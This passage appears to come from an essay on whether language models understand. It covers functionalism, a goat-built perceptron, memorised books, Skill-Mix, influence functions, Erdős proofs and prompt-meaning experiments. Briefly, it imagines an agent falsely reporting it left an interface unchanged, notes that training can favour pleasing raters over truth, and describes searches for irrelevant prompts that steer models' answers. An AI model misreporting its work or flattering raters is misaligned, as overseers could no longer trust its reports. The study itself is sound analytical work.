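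The philosophical view behind this is functionalism, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury brings about and that makes a creature wince and avoid whatever injured it. On this view it doesn't matter whether neurons or silicon play the role. Unlike behaviourism, which considers only inputs and outputs, functionalism also considers how the states in between affect each other. Several philosophers who commented at Daily Nous accused the commentary of behaviourism. But its premise about evidence is weaker than either doctrine, because someone can treat behaviour as a sign of understanding without thinking that understanding consists of behaviour.

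One of those commenters, the philosopher Tim Maudlin, raised an objection that goes back to Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, with a stored reply to every possible conversation. It would converse perfectly by looking up each reply, and it would understand nothing. Block's machine shows that understanding can't simply be producing the right outputs. Whether language models resemble it is a separate question. Millière and Buckner point out that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Maudlin accepts that a complete table of replies would be larger than the visible universe, but replies that the point was always conceptual. The size still matters, though, when we infer understanding from behaviour. If no such table can exist, a system that converses well must be doing something other than looking up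 replies, and that might count as understanding.

Maudlin's other argument, about evidence, is harder to dismiss. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that a nearby factory makes convincing imitations. Similarly, good conversation from a human is strong evidence of understanding because we know that humans work roughly as we do. The same conversation is weaker evidence when it comes from a machine built to converse. This justifies requiring more proof from machines, which Chen and his co-authors consider a bias, but it doesn't justify rejecting all proof.

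Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), comes close to such a refusal. He argues that humans and models aren't comparable black boxes, because people designed the models and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". He writes that this already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to bring in understanding. But this describes how models are trained, and engineers who know it still don't know what procedure a given network ended up with. Bergen admits of his own field that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci says he would accept general intelligence if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain. No physical system could meet that condition once its mechanism was fully known. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, the same reasoning would imply that people don't understand anything.

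Salvaggio (2026) makes the charge of circularity in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Developers train models to produce behaviour that people take as a sign of intelligence, and Chen and his co-authors then treat that behaviour as evidence. This is a sound warning about conversation. Human raters rewarded answers that struck them as helpful, so a chatbot that seems thoughtful has done what its training rewarded. The warning also applies to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both. Johnson cites a 2025 result in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but this measures only an impression, which is easy to produce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a human-like mind in text that merely resembles the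 products of thought, as people see faces in clouds. People may do this even when they know the text comes from a computer.

Salvaggio describes language models as built for "deceiving functionalists". This charge fits training on human ratings better than training on a reward for passing tests, and it is much weaker where success doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio concedes that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Training a system on some tasks and testing it on others, as schools do, is not circular.

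He would rather say that a model behaves "as if" it knows the law than that it does know it. That distinction is useful only if behaving as if you know the law differs from knowing it. He mentions one difference, that current systems don't value truth as a lawyer must. But that is a difference in behaviour, so Chen and his co-authors could count it as evidence too. His example of writing about police brutality is stronger, because a model has never felt a baton in its back. However, understanding a request to repair a login function seems to depend little on having felt anything.

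### A neural network made of goats

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks that his colleagues use words such as "understanding" too freely. To show this, he built and trained a simple neural network inside an old strategy game (de Wynter, 2026, *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*). In the network, a goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1 (IBM, 2026).

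The network is a perceptron, the simplest kind, and according to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, it consists of two XNOR gates and an AND gate. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total is high enough. When inputs and weights can only be +1 or −1, an XNOR gate can do the multiplication, because it outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs match. The AND gate then fires only if both products are positive:

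$$y=1\quad\text{if and only if}\quad w_1x_1=w_2x_2=1$$

De Wynter also proves that the game is Turing-complete, so with enough room and time it could run any program, including a language model. So could a sufficiently elaborate arrangement of Lego, or of the Greater Boston area. These systems could all give the same answers to prompts, but people would probably be much more willing to attribute understanding to some than to others. He concludes that researchers have to state what they are measuring, because otherwise the interpretation depends on what the system looks like.

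IBM reports that 57% of the hundreds of papers de Wynter had reviewed over two years assumed from the start that language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study such a trait, 77% concluded that it exists. He recommends that experimenters begin by assuming that whatever they observe isn't unique to language models. For the login instruction, this would mean replacing the claim that "the agent understands 'interface'" with something one could check on any system, such as how often other programs still run after the repair.

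None of this shows that models don't understand. De Wynter says he argues neither for nor against understanding, and he told 404 Media that he wanted to show that "we anthropomorphize too readily". A functionalist can accept the title of his paper as it stands. On that view, if goats carried out every operation of a language model, the whole arrangement would understand whatever the model understands, much as Searle's critics attributed understanding to the room as a whole. People who find that absurd, and count it against functionalism, are relying on the same intuition that Searle appealed to in 1980. The proof that a game can run any program doesn't make that intuition more reliable. The actual goats compute a function of two inputs, so they provide no evidence about what happens in a network with billions of parameters.

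### Understanding in kinds and degrees

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists prefer to divide understanding into separate abilities, whereas both sides so far have treated it as something a model either has or lacks. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), by Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, distinguishes formal linguistic competence from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and a grasp of what other people want. Humans can lose much of the first and keep abilities that the second relies on. Some people with severe aphasia, for example, have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic or play chess. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that language models had become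 very good at the formal side while their functional competence remained patchy.

The evidence on the formal side is strong. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which models generally continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Models trained only on text in which each verb stood right beside its subject still chose the correct verb form when many words separated the two. This suggests that they had learned something about sentence structure, beyond which words tend to be neighbours. In the login repair, the programmer can therefore conclude very little from a well-written report, because an agent can write "I left the public interface unchanged" in perfect English after changing it.

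Functional competence is harder to measure, because a model can score well for the wrong reasons. Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned to recognise malignant skin lesions partly by noticing rulers, which doctors tend to include when they photograph such lesions. She also describes an arithmetic problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

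Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. People who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do school arithmetic, so one skill is a fair guide to related ones. This is often not true of models, and she concludes that if they have world models at all, "those internal models are not like ours". The Apple results date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish what current models do. Humans are uneven too. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that both people and models are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion. They also note that a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Even with these caveats, an agent that respects a public interface in one project may not do so in another that looks equally easy to the programmer.

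Beckmann and Queloz explain the unevenness by looking at mechanisms. They define understanding as grasping how things connect, and they distinguish three levels.

- Conceptual understanding means having an internal state that ties together the many ways in which a single thing can appear. They cite one in Claude that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. For the login task, the agent would need something similar that links "public interface" with function names, inputs and the programs that call them.
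- State-of-the-world understanding connects such concepts into facts and keeps the facts up to date. An agent would register that `log_in` takes an email address and a password, and that the database stores addresses in lower case.
- Principled understanding replaces a mass of separate facts with a rule that generates them. An agent at this level would have more than a stock of examples of broken programs. It would have a general procedure for working out which changes to a function break the code that calls it.

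Distinguishing levels of understanding helps because a single model can be at different levels for different tasks. Beckmann and Queloz expect shortcuts to survive alongside the better mechanisms, so an agent might apply a general rule in a familiar programming language and rely on surface resemblance in a rare one. Their conclusion depends on how they define understanding. Bender could accept every mechanism they describe and reply that it connects linguistic forms with other forms, which is less than she means by understanding.

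Her objection brings back the question of how a model's internal states could be about anything outside language. Millière and Buckner set out three conditions that philosophers usually require: the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. A state can be wrong only if there is something it is supposed to track, and many philosophers think the history that produced the state determines what that is. For example, a frog's brain has a state that flies trigger and bees occasionally trigger too. It counts as a fly detector that sometimes makes mistakes, rather than a correct detector of flies or bees, because it evolved for catching flies.

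Pretraining favours internal states that help predict words, so on this account those states may represent only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training changes this. When raters reward factual accuracy, training favours states that track facts. Rewarding code that passes tests similarly seems to favour states that track what code does. Surprisingly, the argument implies that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. But it depends on the reward. If raters prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, training favours states that track what pleases raters.

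In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell and colleagues reject the comparison between language models and individual minds. They group the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have learned. On this view, asking whether a model understands would be like asking whether a library does. This view explains how a model can give an expert's answer without having any expert's experience, and it draws attention to whose knowledge the model passes on.

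The library comparison doesn't easily account for anything new that a model produces. Millière and Buckner discuss a related view, "bibliotechnism", on which a model's words have meaning only because the model inherits it from human writers. But models sometimes draw a picture out of typed characters and make up names for its parts, and no human writer gave those names their meaning. Harvey Lederman and Mahowald, who proposed the view and raised this problem themselves, respond that it may be right to attribute intentions to a model if doing so best explains its behaviour. The library comparison also fits agents poorly, because they can act on instructions, for example by editing code. A bureaucracy is a better comparison for agents because it acts on written instructions and can misread them. People also argue about whether a bureaucracy understood a rule, even though no single official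 read the whole file.

### Which disputes are about the word

A bureaucracy is also answerable to somebody, and some people consider this part of understanding. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) describes human intelligence as social, embodied and collective, so testing a machine on its own leaves out much of what matters. Beckmann and Queloz mention a weaker social requirement, that other people must be able to judge whether someone has applied a concept correctly. They think models plausibly meet it, since people correct models both in training and in use. But a model can be open to correction without being answerable. A programmer who breaks the interface can be asked why and may lose the contract. An AI agent can produce an explanation, but any loss falls on the company or the customer.

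How we define an ability can settle whether models have it before anyone runs a test. Millière and Buckner use reasoning as an example. On one philosophical account, a person reasons only if they take their premises to support their conclusion, which requires beliefs. If models have no beliefs, then on this account they can't reason, even if they complete proofs. On a less demanding account, reasoning means applying a general procedure regardless of the subject matter, which researchers can test for. People who hold different accounts could therefore agree on every observation of a model and still disagree about whether it reasons.

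The same can happen with the login instruction. Suppose the agent fixes the test without changing the inputs of `log_in`. It might have worked out that other programs depend on them, or the shortest repair might not have required changing them. Which of these happened is a factual question that further tests or a look inside the network could answer. Whether to call the result understanding when nobody can hold the agent responsible is a decision about how to use the word.

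| Definition of understanding | What it requires of the login agent | Questions of fact | Questions about the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the world | Its word "interface" connects with the actual functions and with what the programmer means | Whether training on test results produced internal states that track how code behaves | Whether a connection that reaches the model only as text is enough |
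| Function | It keeps other programs working, whatever the project and however the programmer words the request | How often it succeeds, and whether it still does so in unfamiliar code | Whether reliable success is understanding or only behaviour "as if" |
| Internal mechanism | It has an internal state that separates the functions' inputs from the login page, and this state guides the edit | Whether such a state exists, and whether altering it alters the edit | Which level of mechanism deserves the name |
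| Social accountability | Someone can hold it to the restriction and make it answer for a breach | Who bears the cost of a broken interface, and whether the agent corrects the fault when challenged | Whether answering to others is part of understanding or a separate reason for trust |

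## Whether models only recombine text they have seen

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a model as stitching together sequences that it observed in training. Yet most ten-token sequences in new text may not appear even in a large training set. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) compared new text with the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and emails that contains 334 billion tokens and is used to train models. They took Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff date and found that 98% of the ten-token sequences in them appeared nowhere in the Pile. A table of observed continuations would have no entry for nearly all of these sequences, and it would cover even fewer long prompts, so a model has to generalise somehow.

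### Falling back on shorter phrases

The crudest way to generalise is to ignore the start of the context. A table with no entry for "the tired old dog slept on the" may still have one for "slept on the". Older n-gram models relied on short contexts like this. One trained on Jane Austen produced "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign against building superhuman AI, reprints this sample and argues that if language models did no more than these older models, their text would read like this too.

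Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how much of a model's behaviour such rules can describe. He trained a small network on children's stories written by GPT-4 and compared its predictions with simple rules. Each rule takes up to seven of the latest tokens and keeps, drops or ignores the identity of each one. This gives a pattern α, and the rule predicts the next token t from how often t followed that pattern in the training text:

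$$R_\alpha(t)=\frac{\#\{\alpha t\}}{\#\{\alpha *\}}$$

The numerator counts how many times t came next, and the denominator counts how many times anything came next. In one story, the network and the rule for "loved to" both predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", but the next word in the story was "climb".

The network's top prediction matched a rule's top prediction 79% of the time on the stories, and 68% of the time when Nguyen repeated the test with a larger network on Wikipedia. For each prediction, Nguyen chose whichever of 378 rules came closest to the network's, so these figures support the parrot description less strongly than they seem to. A single fixed rule, which used the longest phrase of up to seven tokens that occurred in the training text, matched the network only 56.7% of the time on the stories.

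Nguyen calls his rules a description, not an explanation, because nobody can say in advance which rule will fit. Much of the network's skill may lie in choosing the rule. A match between a rule's prediction and the network's is also weak evidence that the network uses that rule, because a person who understood the story would often predict the same word. If each prediction had an independent 79% chance of matching, 20 in a row would all match less than 1% of the time. Nguyen himself thinks the best models of 2024, which are now old, clearly went well beyond these rules.

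### Copying whole passages

Models can also copy, sometimes for thousands of words. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025 in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They supplied only a short piece of a book's opening and compared the model's continuation with the original. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched almost exactly. Even a model that guessed each next word correctly 90% of the time would get 100 in a row right only about once in 38,000 attempts, so a match of this length is good evidence of memorisation.

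For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest matching passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score doesn't show how much of the book it had memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and none of the models could continue it.

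These books aren't typical of the training data. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that another model was already known to have memorised, and famous novels presumably appear on the web in many copies and quotations. Even so, most of their runs recovered 10% of the book or less, and none of the models could continue *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel, past its opening. Some outputs are simply copies, so "stitching together" is too weak a description of them, but long copies are hard to get from most books.

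Matching words also misses the reuse of characters and events. GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count, but it wrote a version of the opening scene that used George R. R. Martin's characters and events in mostly new sentences. In its version, a shadow "emerged from the trees, tall and gaunt". In the book, a tall, gaunt shadow emerges from the dark of the wood at the same point.

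### How much of a model's ordinary text is new

Extraction experiments show what a model can copy when someone tries to make it copy. To find out what models do otherwise, Merrill and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, because they could search all of its training text. They had the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, write 500 documents without a prompt. They compared these with later Reddit posts and papers rather than with documents held back from the Pile, because a quarter of the held-back documents shared a 50-token sequence with the training text.

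| Length of sequence | Share that is new in Pythia's text | Share that is new in people's text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia repeated sequences of more than four tokens from the Pile, its training data, more often than people did, but most of its longer sequences were new. Many of the copied ones came from software licences and the standard opening lines of programs. One 64-token stretch of a licence appears about 45,000 times in the Pile, and human programmers paste it too.

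Larger models copied more, and the way the software picked tokens also affected copying. When the software always took the most likely token, the share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93% to 69%. A method that searches for the most probable text overall produced a document with 408 consecutive tokens from the training data. Pythia is an early family of models with no post-training, so these percentages may not hold for current chatbots.

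New wording alone proves little, because choosing words at random also produces it. A better test is to ask the model for something specific that the training text is unlikely to contain, and check whether the output matches the request.

### Combinations too numerous to have been seen

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test. It uses a list of 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The model is given k skills and one topic, picked at random, and must write a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. In one case, GPT-4 had to write about duelling and include a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. Its duellist called his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and blamed any defeat on uneven ground. The text was one sentence too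 long, and GPT-4 fixed this when asked to check its answer. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for tasks with four skills.

With five skills there are about 79 million ways to choose them, and 100 topics for each. But a large number of possible tasks doesn't prove that the training text lacks them, since the training text is also large. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how many combinations it could contain. Suppose an average skill appears in a fraction p_s of short passages, an average topic in a fraction p_t, and the training data has L such passages. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of all combinations that could have appeared in training is at most

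$$p_s^{\,k}\,p_t\,L$$

They left out the 17 most common skills and estimated from a public dataset that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. For five skills, the formula then implies that at most about 7% of the combinations could have appeared in training. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of these tasks, so at least two fifths of its successes would have been new combinations even if it had succeeded on every combination that appeared in training. For six skills, the bound falls to 0.1% and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8% of tasks, so nearly all its successes would have been new combinations. For four skills, the formula gives a number above 1, so it doesn't limit how many combinations could have appeared in training.

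Yu and colleagues define a model as going beyond a stochastic parrot if it correctly combines skills and a topic that never appeared together in its training data. GPT-4 met this definition, but they found no similar evidence for any other model they tested.

The argument has some weak points. The researchers could check independence only for pairs of skills, and skills cluster in real texts. A web page about bad arguments, for example, may contain five fallacies in a paragraph. GPT-4's training data is secret, so the public dataset is only a stand-in. GPT-4 graded its own answers, and only the best of three attempts at each task counted. The researchers spot-checked the grades, and human graders disagreed with one another more than GPT-4 disagreed with their average. For each k, they started with 100 combinations and dropped any that contained a common skill, so the 8% probably reflects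 only a few successes. The result makes it likely that GPT-4 combined skills in new ways, but it can't support a precise estimate of how often.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

Skill-Mix infers what the training text lacks from a count. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at the training documents themselves. They wanted to know which documents had made a model's answer more likely. The direct way is to remove a document, train the model again and compare, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. They used an approximation called an influence function instead:

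$$\mathcal{I}(x)=-\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here L(x) is the model's prediction error on document x, f is the log-probability of the answer, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The two gradients measure how L(x) and f change when the parameters change slightly. H measures how the training error curves around the trained parameters, which determines how far a little extra weight on one document would move those parameters. A high score means giving x more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

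Ruis and colleagues scored five million documents for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that required simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation.

For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They almost never found it for the mathematical questions, even when it appeared elsewhere in the five million documents, so the models didn't seem to be retrieving those answers.

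The influential documents for mathematics mostly contained methods. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with other slope questions with different numbers. Documents near the top of the ranking often gave the formula or code for calculating a slope. Facts didn't transfer this way, since a page that gives the height of Everest doesn't help a model name a country's capital. Each document also had less influence on answers to mathematics questions than on answers to factual ones, which suggests that the models drew on many examples of the same method.

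Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures they learned from documents. Applying a procedure is different from repeating an answer, but the procedures still came from people. The login repair could work the same way. Many web pages presumably explain how to convert an email address to lower case, and the agent has to work out that this program needs the conversion and where to add it.

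The study covers only school mathematics on which the models already scored at least 80%. The five million documents are also a small sample of the training data, so an answer missing from the sample might have been present in the rest. This is less of a concern because the factual answers did appear in the same sample. But measuring how documents influence a model's work on one kind of problem does not show whether the model could invent a method that no document contains.

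### Proofs of open problems

Unsolved mathematical problems offer one way to test whether models only recombine text they have seen, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found when its training data ended. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test based on this idea. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were open in August and that he considered difficult and important. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, $300 of computing and 72 hours.

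GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. It succeeded in all six attempts on one problem and all four on another, so luck can't easily explain those two. It failed on most of the problems, usually after several attempts at each.

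These results are few but hard to explain as copying. No solution to any of the problems was known in August, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds that the training data of every model tested ended by June. The agent had no internet access, but it could look up techniques in an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. An old paper could contain a forgotten proof, but that seems unlikely because an expert chose the problems for having resisted serious attempts.

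Astra's proposals must have been far better than random, because there are so many possible proofs that random guesses would never produce a correct one within the budget. A defender of the parrot description might credit Lean instead, since a program that rejects bad proofs can turn a stream of guesses into a correct result, but Lean only checks the proofs that the model proposes.

OpenAI has claimed much more. In May, one of its models disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts from an unnamed internal model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families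 of related results, and a typical result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science.

Much of this still needs checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean at that point. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the result is new, whereas Bloom's list fixed in advance which problems counted as open. Reports also disagree about outside support. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, while International Business Times' *OpenAI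 Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group has not endorsed them.

It is also unclear how much people helped. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* repeats a report that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, which could have contained useful hints. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as "unverified" until others can use the model and replicate the results.

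By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems on Epoch AI's list had solutions, and Epoch AI credits OpenAI's release with many of them. A handful of proofs that pass an independent check is enough to show novelty, so the case doesn't depend on the manuscript on the Unique Games Conjecture or the other unchecked manuscripts.

Human text may not limit what a model can learn. If Anyone Builds It cites AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system from 2017 that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players within three days. Language models start from human text, but reinforcement learning can strengthen any method that earns a reward, including one that no document describes. However, Go is far simpler than most of what people ask of language models, and If Anyone Builds It also says that the example doesn't show how far language models will get.

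### What "stitching together" can still mean

If the phrase means that models mostly copy long passages, the measurements of Pythia contradict it, although the copied novels show that models sometimes do. If it means that a model looks up which token usually follows the last few, it can't explain correct answers in contexts that no table covers. GPT-4's results on Skill-Mix are moderate evidence against the more cautious claim that models can only combine ideas that people have already combined, and the Erdős proofs are much stronger evidence against it.

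Models may still be recombining smaller or more abstract pieces, such as methods and theorems. The May disproof fits this reading because it relied on a deep known theorem. It took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because nobody had yet put that theorem into Lean. Human mathematicians also build new proofs from known theorems, so recombining in this sense does not distinguish models from people.

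Bender allows that a remix can be new, so a new proof doesn't contradict her own reading of the description. She claims that the model produces text without reference to meaning, and the proof doesn't settle whether it does. Lean checks a proof by applying rules to symbols, much as the man in Searle's room does, and few people think that Lean understands mathematics. But if the description is compatible with a model solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, it gives a programmer no reason to expect an agent to fail at a repair just because nobody has made it before.

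## Whether models respond to what an instruction means

Experimenters can test part of the claim that models work "without any reference to meaning" by rewriting instructions. If a system responds to what an instruction means, its behaviour should change when the meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. "Leave the public interface alone, but get the login test to pass" should lead an agent to the same kind of repair as the original request. "Get the login test to pass, even if you have to change the public interface" should also allow repairs that change the interface.

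### Nonsense prompts that worked

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. An instructive prompt joined the two sentences with a phrase such as "Are we justified in saying that". A misleading prompt contained a question about something else, such as whether the first sentence was sports news. An irrelevant prompt contained a remark about boiling fish flakes for stock.

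The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Given the same number of solved examples, they did about as well with irrelevant prompts as with instructive ones. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many written instructions, could do the task without examples. It scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?" Every sentence was grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have answered yes each time and scored 52.7%.

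The models made some use of the prompts, since they did much worse when nothing joined the two sentences. They also responded to the meaning of the answer words. When ALBERT had to answer "no" for yes and "yes" for no, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 points lower.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) changed the solved examples that users put before a task. They tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout.

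Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested whether models learn to use the meaning of instructions during training. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on hundreds of tasks, but replaced each task description with a list of permitted answers, or removed it if the task had no such list. The model did almost as well on new tasks as one trained on the full descriptions. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, ordinary instruction training with one example per task raised the score from about 13% to 43%. Random guessing from the list scored 42.6%, so the model had perhaps learned little more than to give an answer of the right form. With 200 examples per task, it reached 52%, which guessing doesn't explain.

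All three experiments assume that people would behave differently. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving the prompts to several hundred online workers. With an irrelevant prompt, people also tended to guess that they should judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. When the text between the sentences was a complaint about Middle English, people scored 79%, GPT-4 75% and T0++ 83%. Good results with irrelevant prompts therefore don't count against the models, since guessing the likely task is a sensible response to a useless instruction.

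People and most of the models did respond differently to misleading prompts. The researchers chose sentences for which the stated question and the usual one had opposite answers, so each answer showed which question the respondent was answering. People mostly answered the stated question, while T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-trained model, mostly answered the usual one. GPT-4 came closest to people, but its performance varied a lot between prompts, and it failed on one that asked whether two sentences meant the same thing.

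The finding about random answers also depends on the model. A model can't learn an alternative rule from random answers in the examples, but it can from consistently reversed ones, such as labelling every favourable film review "negative". A model that learned the reversed rule perfectly would score 0% against the true labels. According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models largely kept to the usual meanings, while some large ones followed the reversed labels. GPT-3's accuracy fell to the level of guessing but no lower. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction training weakened the ability to follow reversed labels, and that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

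*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models still struggle with reversed labels. On one set of film reviews, 51.6% of answers matched the reversed labels, which is about chance. The paper also emphasizes a "semantic override rate", the share of answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, of exactly zero. With two labels, the reversed label always differs from the true one, so the rate would be zero even for a model that had learned the new rule perfectly.

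None of these experiments used a model from 2026, but the strong version of their conclusion can't hold for current systems. Amazon's model did well on IFBench, where the constraints vary from prompt to prompt. A model that responded only to the general type of task would meet those constraints only by chance.

Irrelevant text can still influence answers. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for irrelevant prompts that push models towards a chosen result, such as option A in a multiple-choice test or an even number in a school mathematics problem. The prompts it found usually worked better than a direct order such as "Always pick an even number". The comparison is a little unfair, because the order conflicts with solving the problem. If the correct answer is 7, a model that gives 7 may have understood both requests and given priority to solving the problem. The search also selects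 unusually effective prompts, so ordinary stray text probably has less influence. But the meaning of an irrelevant sentence can't explain why it produces even numbers, so the models must be responding to something else in it.

### What people leave unsaid

People often mean more than they say. If a programmer asks "Did you run all the tests?" and a colleague answers "The server was down", the colleague means no. Linguists call this unstated meaning an implicature. Implicatures matter for instructions because, as in the login request, writers seldom spell out everything they want.

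*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) tested whether models could tell if replies of this sort meant yes or no. Three groups did much worse than people: models with pretraining only, models trained further on conversations, and models trained on standard datasets with a shared instruction for each dataset. Models whose training included a new instruction with every example did significantly better, and their accuracy rose most consistently with size. The researchers suspect the variety of tasks made the difference. Kung and Peng had studied training in which one description covers many examples, so their result may be weak evidence about models trained on more varied requests. But yes-or-no answers are fairly easy to guess, and a model that picks the right one may still not act on it.

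Training can also target implied meaning directly. *Understand the Implication* (2025) describes training models on written reasoning about what a speaker meant and reports an 11.12% improvement over training on the right answers alone.

More reasoning doesn't always bring a model closer to the intended meaning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines the words "some" and "or". A programmer who says that some of the tests pass normally implies that others fail, although the sentence is still true if they all pass. GPT-5 interpreted these words more literally as it reasoned more. This happened in both answer formats, and an increasing tendency to answer "yes" can't explain it.

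The results for Anthropic's models depended on the format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to move towards the implied meaning in yes-or-no questions, but much of this shift came from saying "yes" more often in general, and the trend reversed when it had three options. Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the implied meaning in yes-or-no questions and stayed level with three options. Testing only one format could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about how reasoning affects comprehension.

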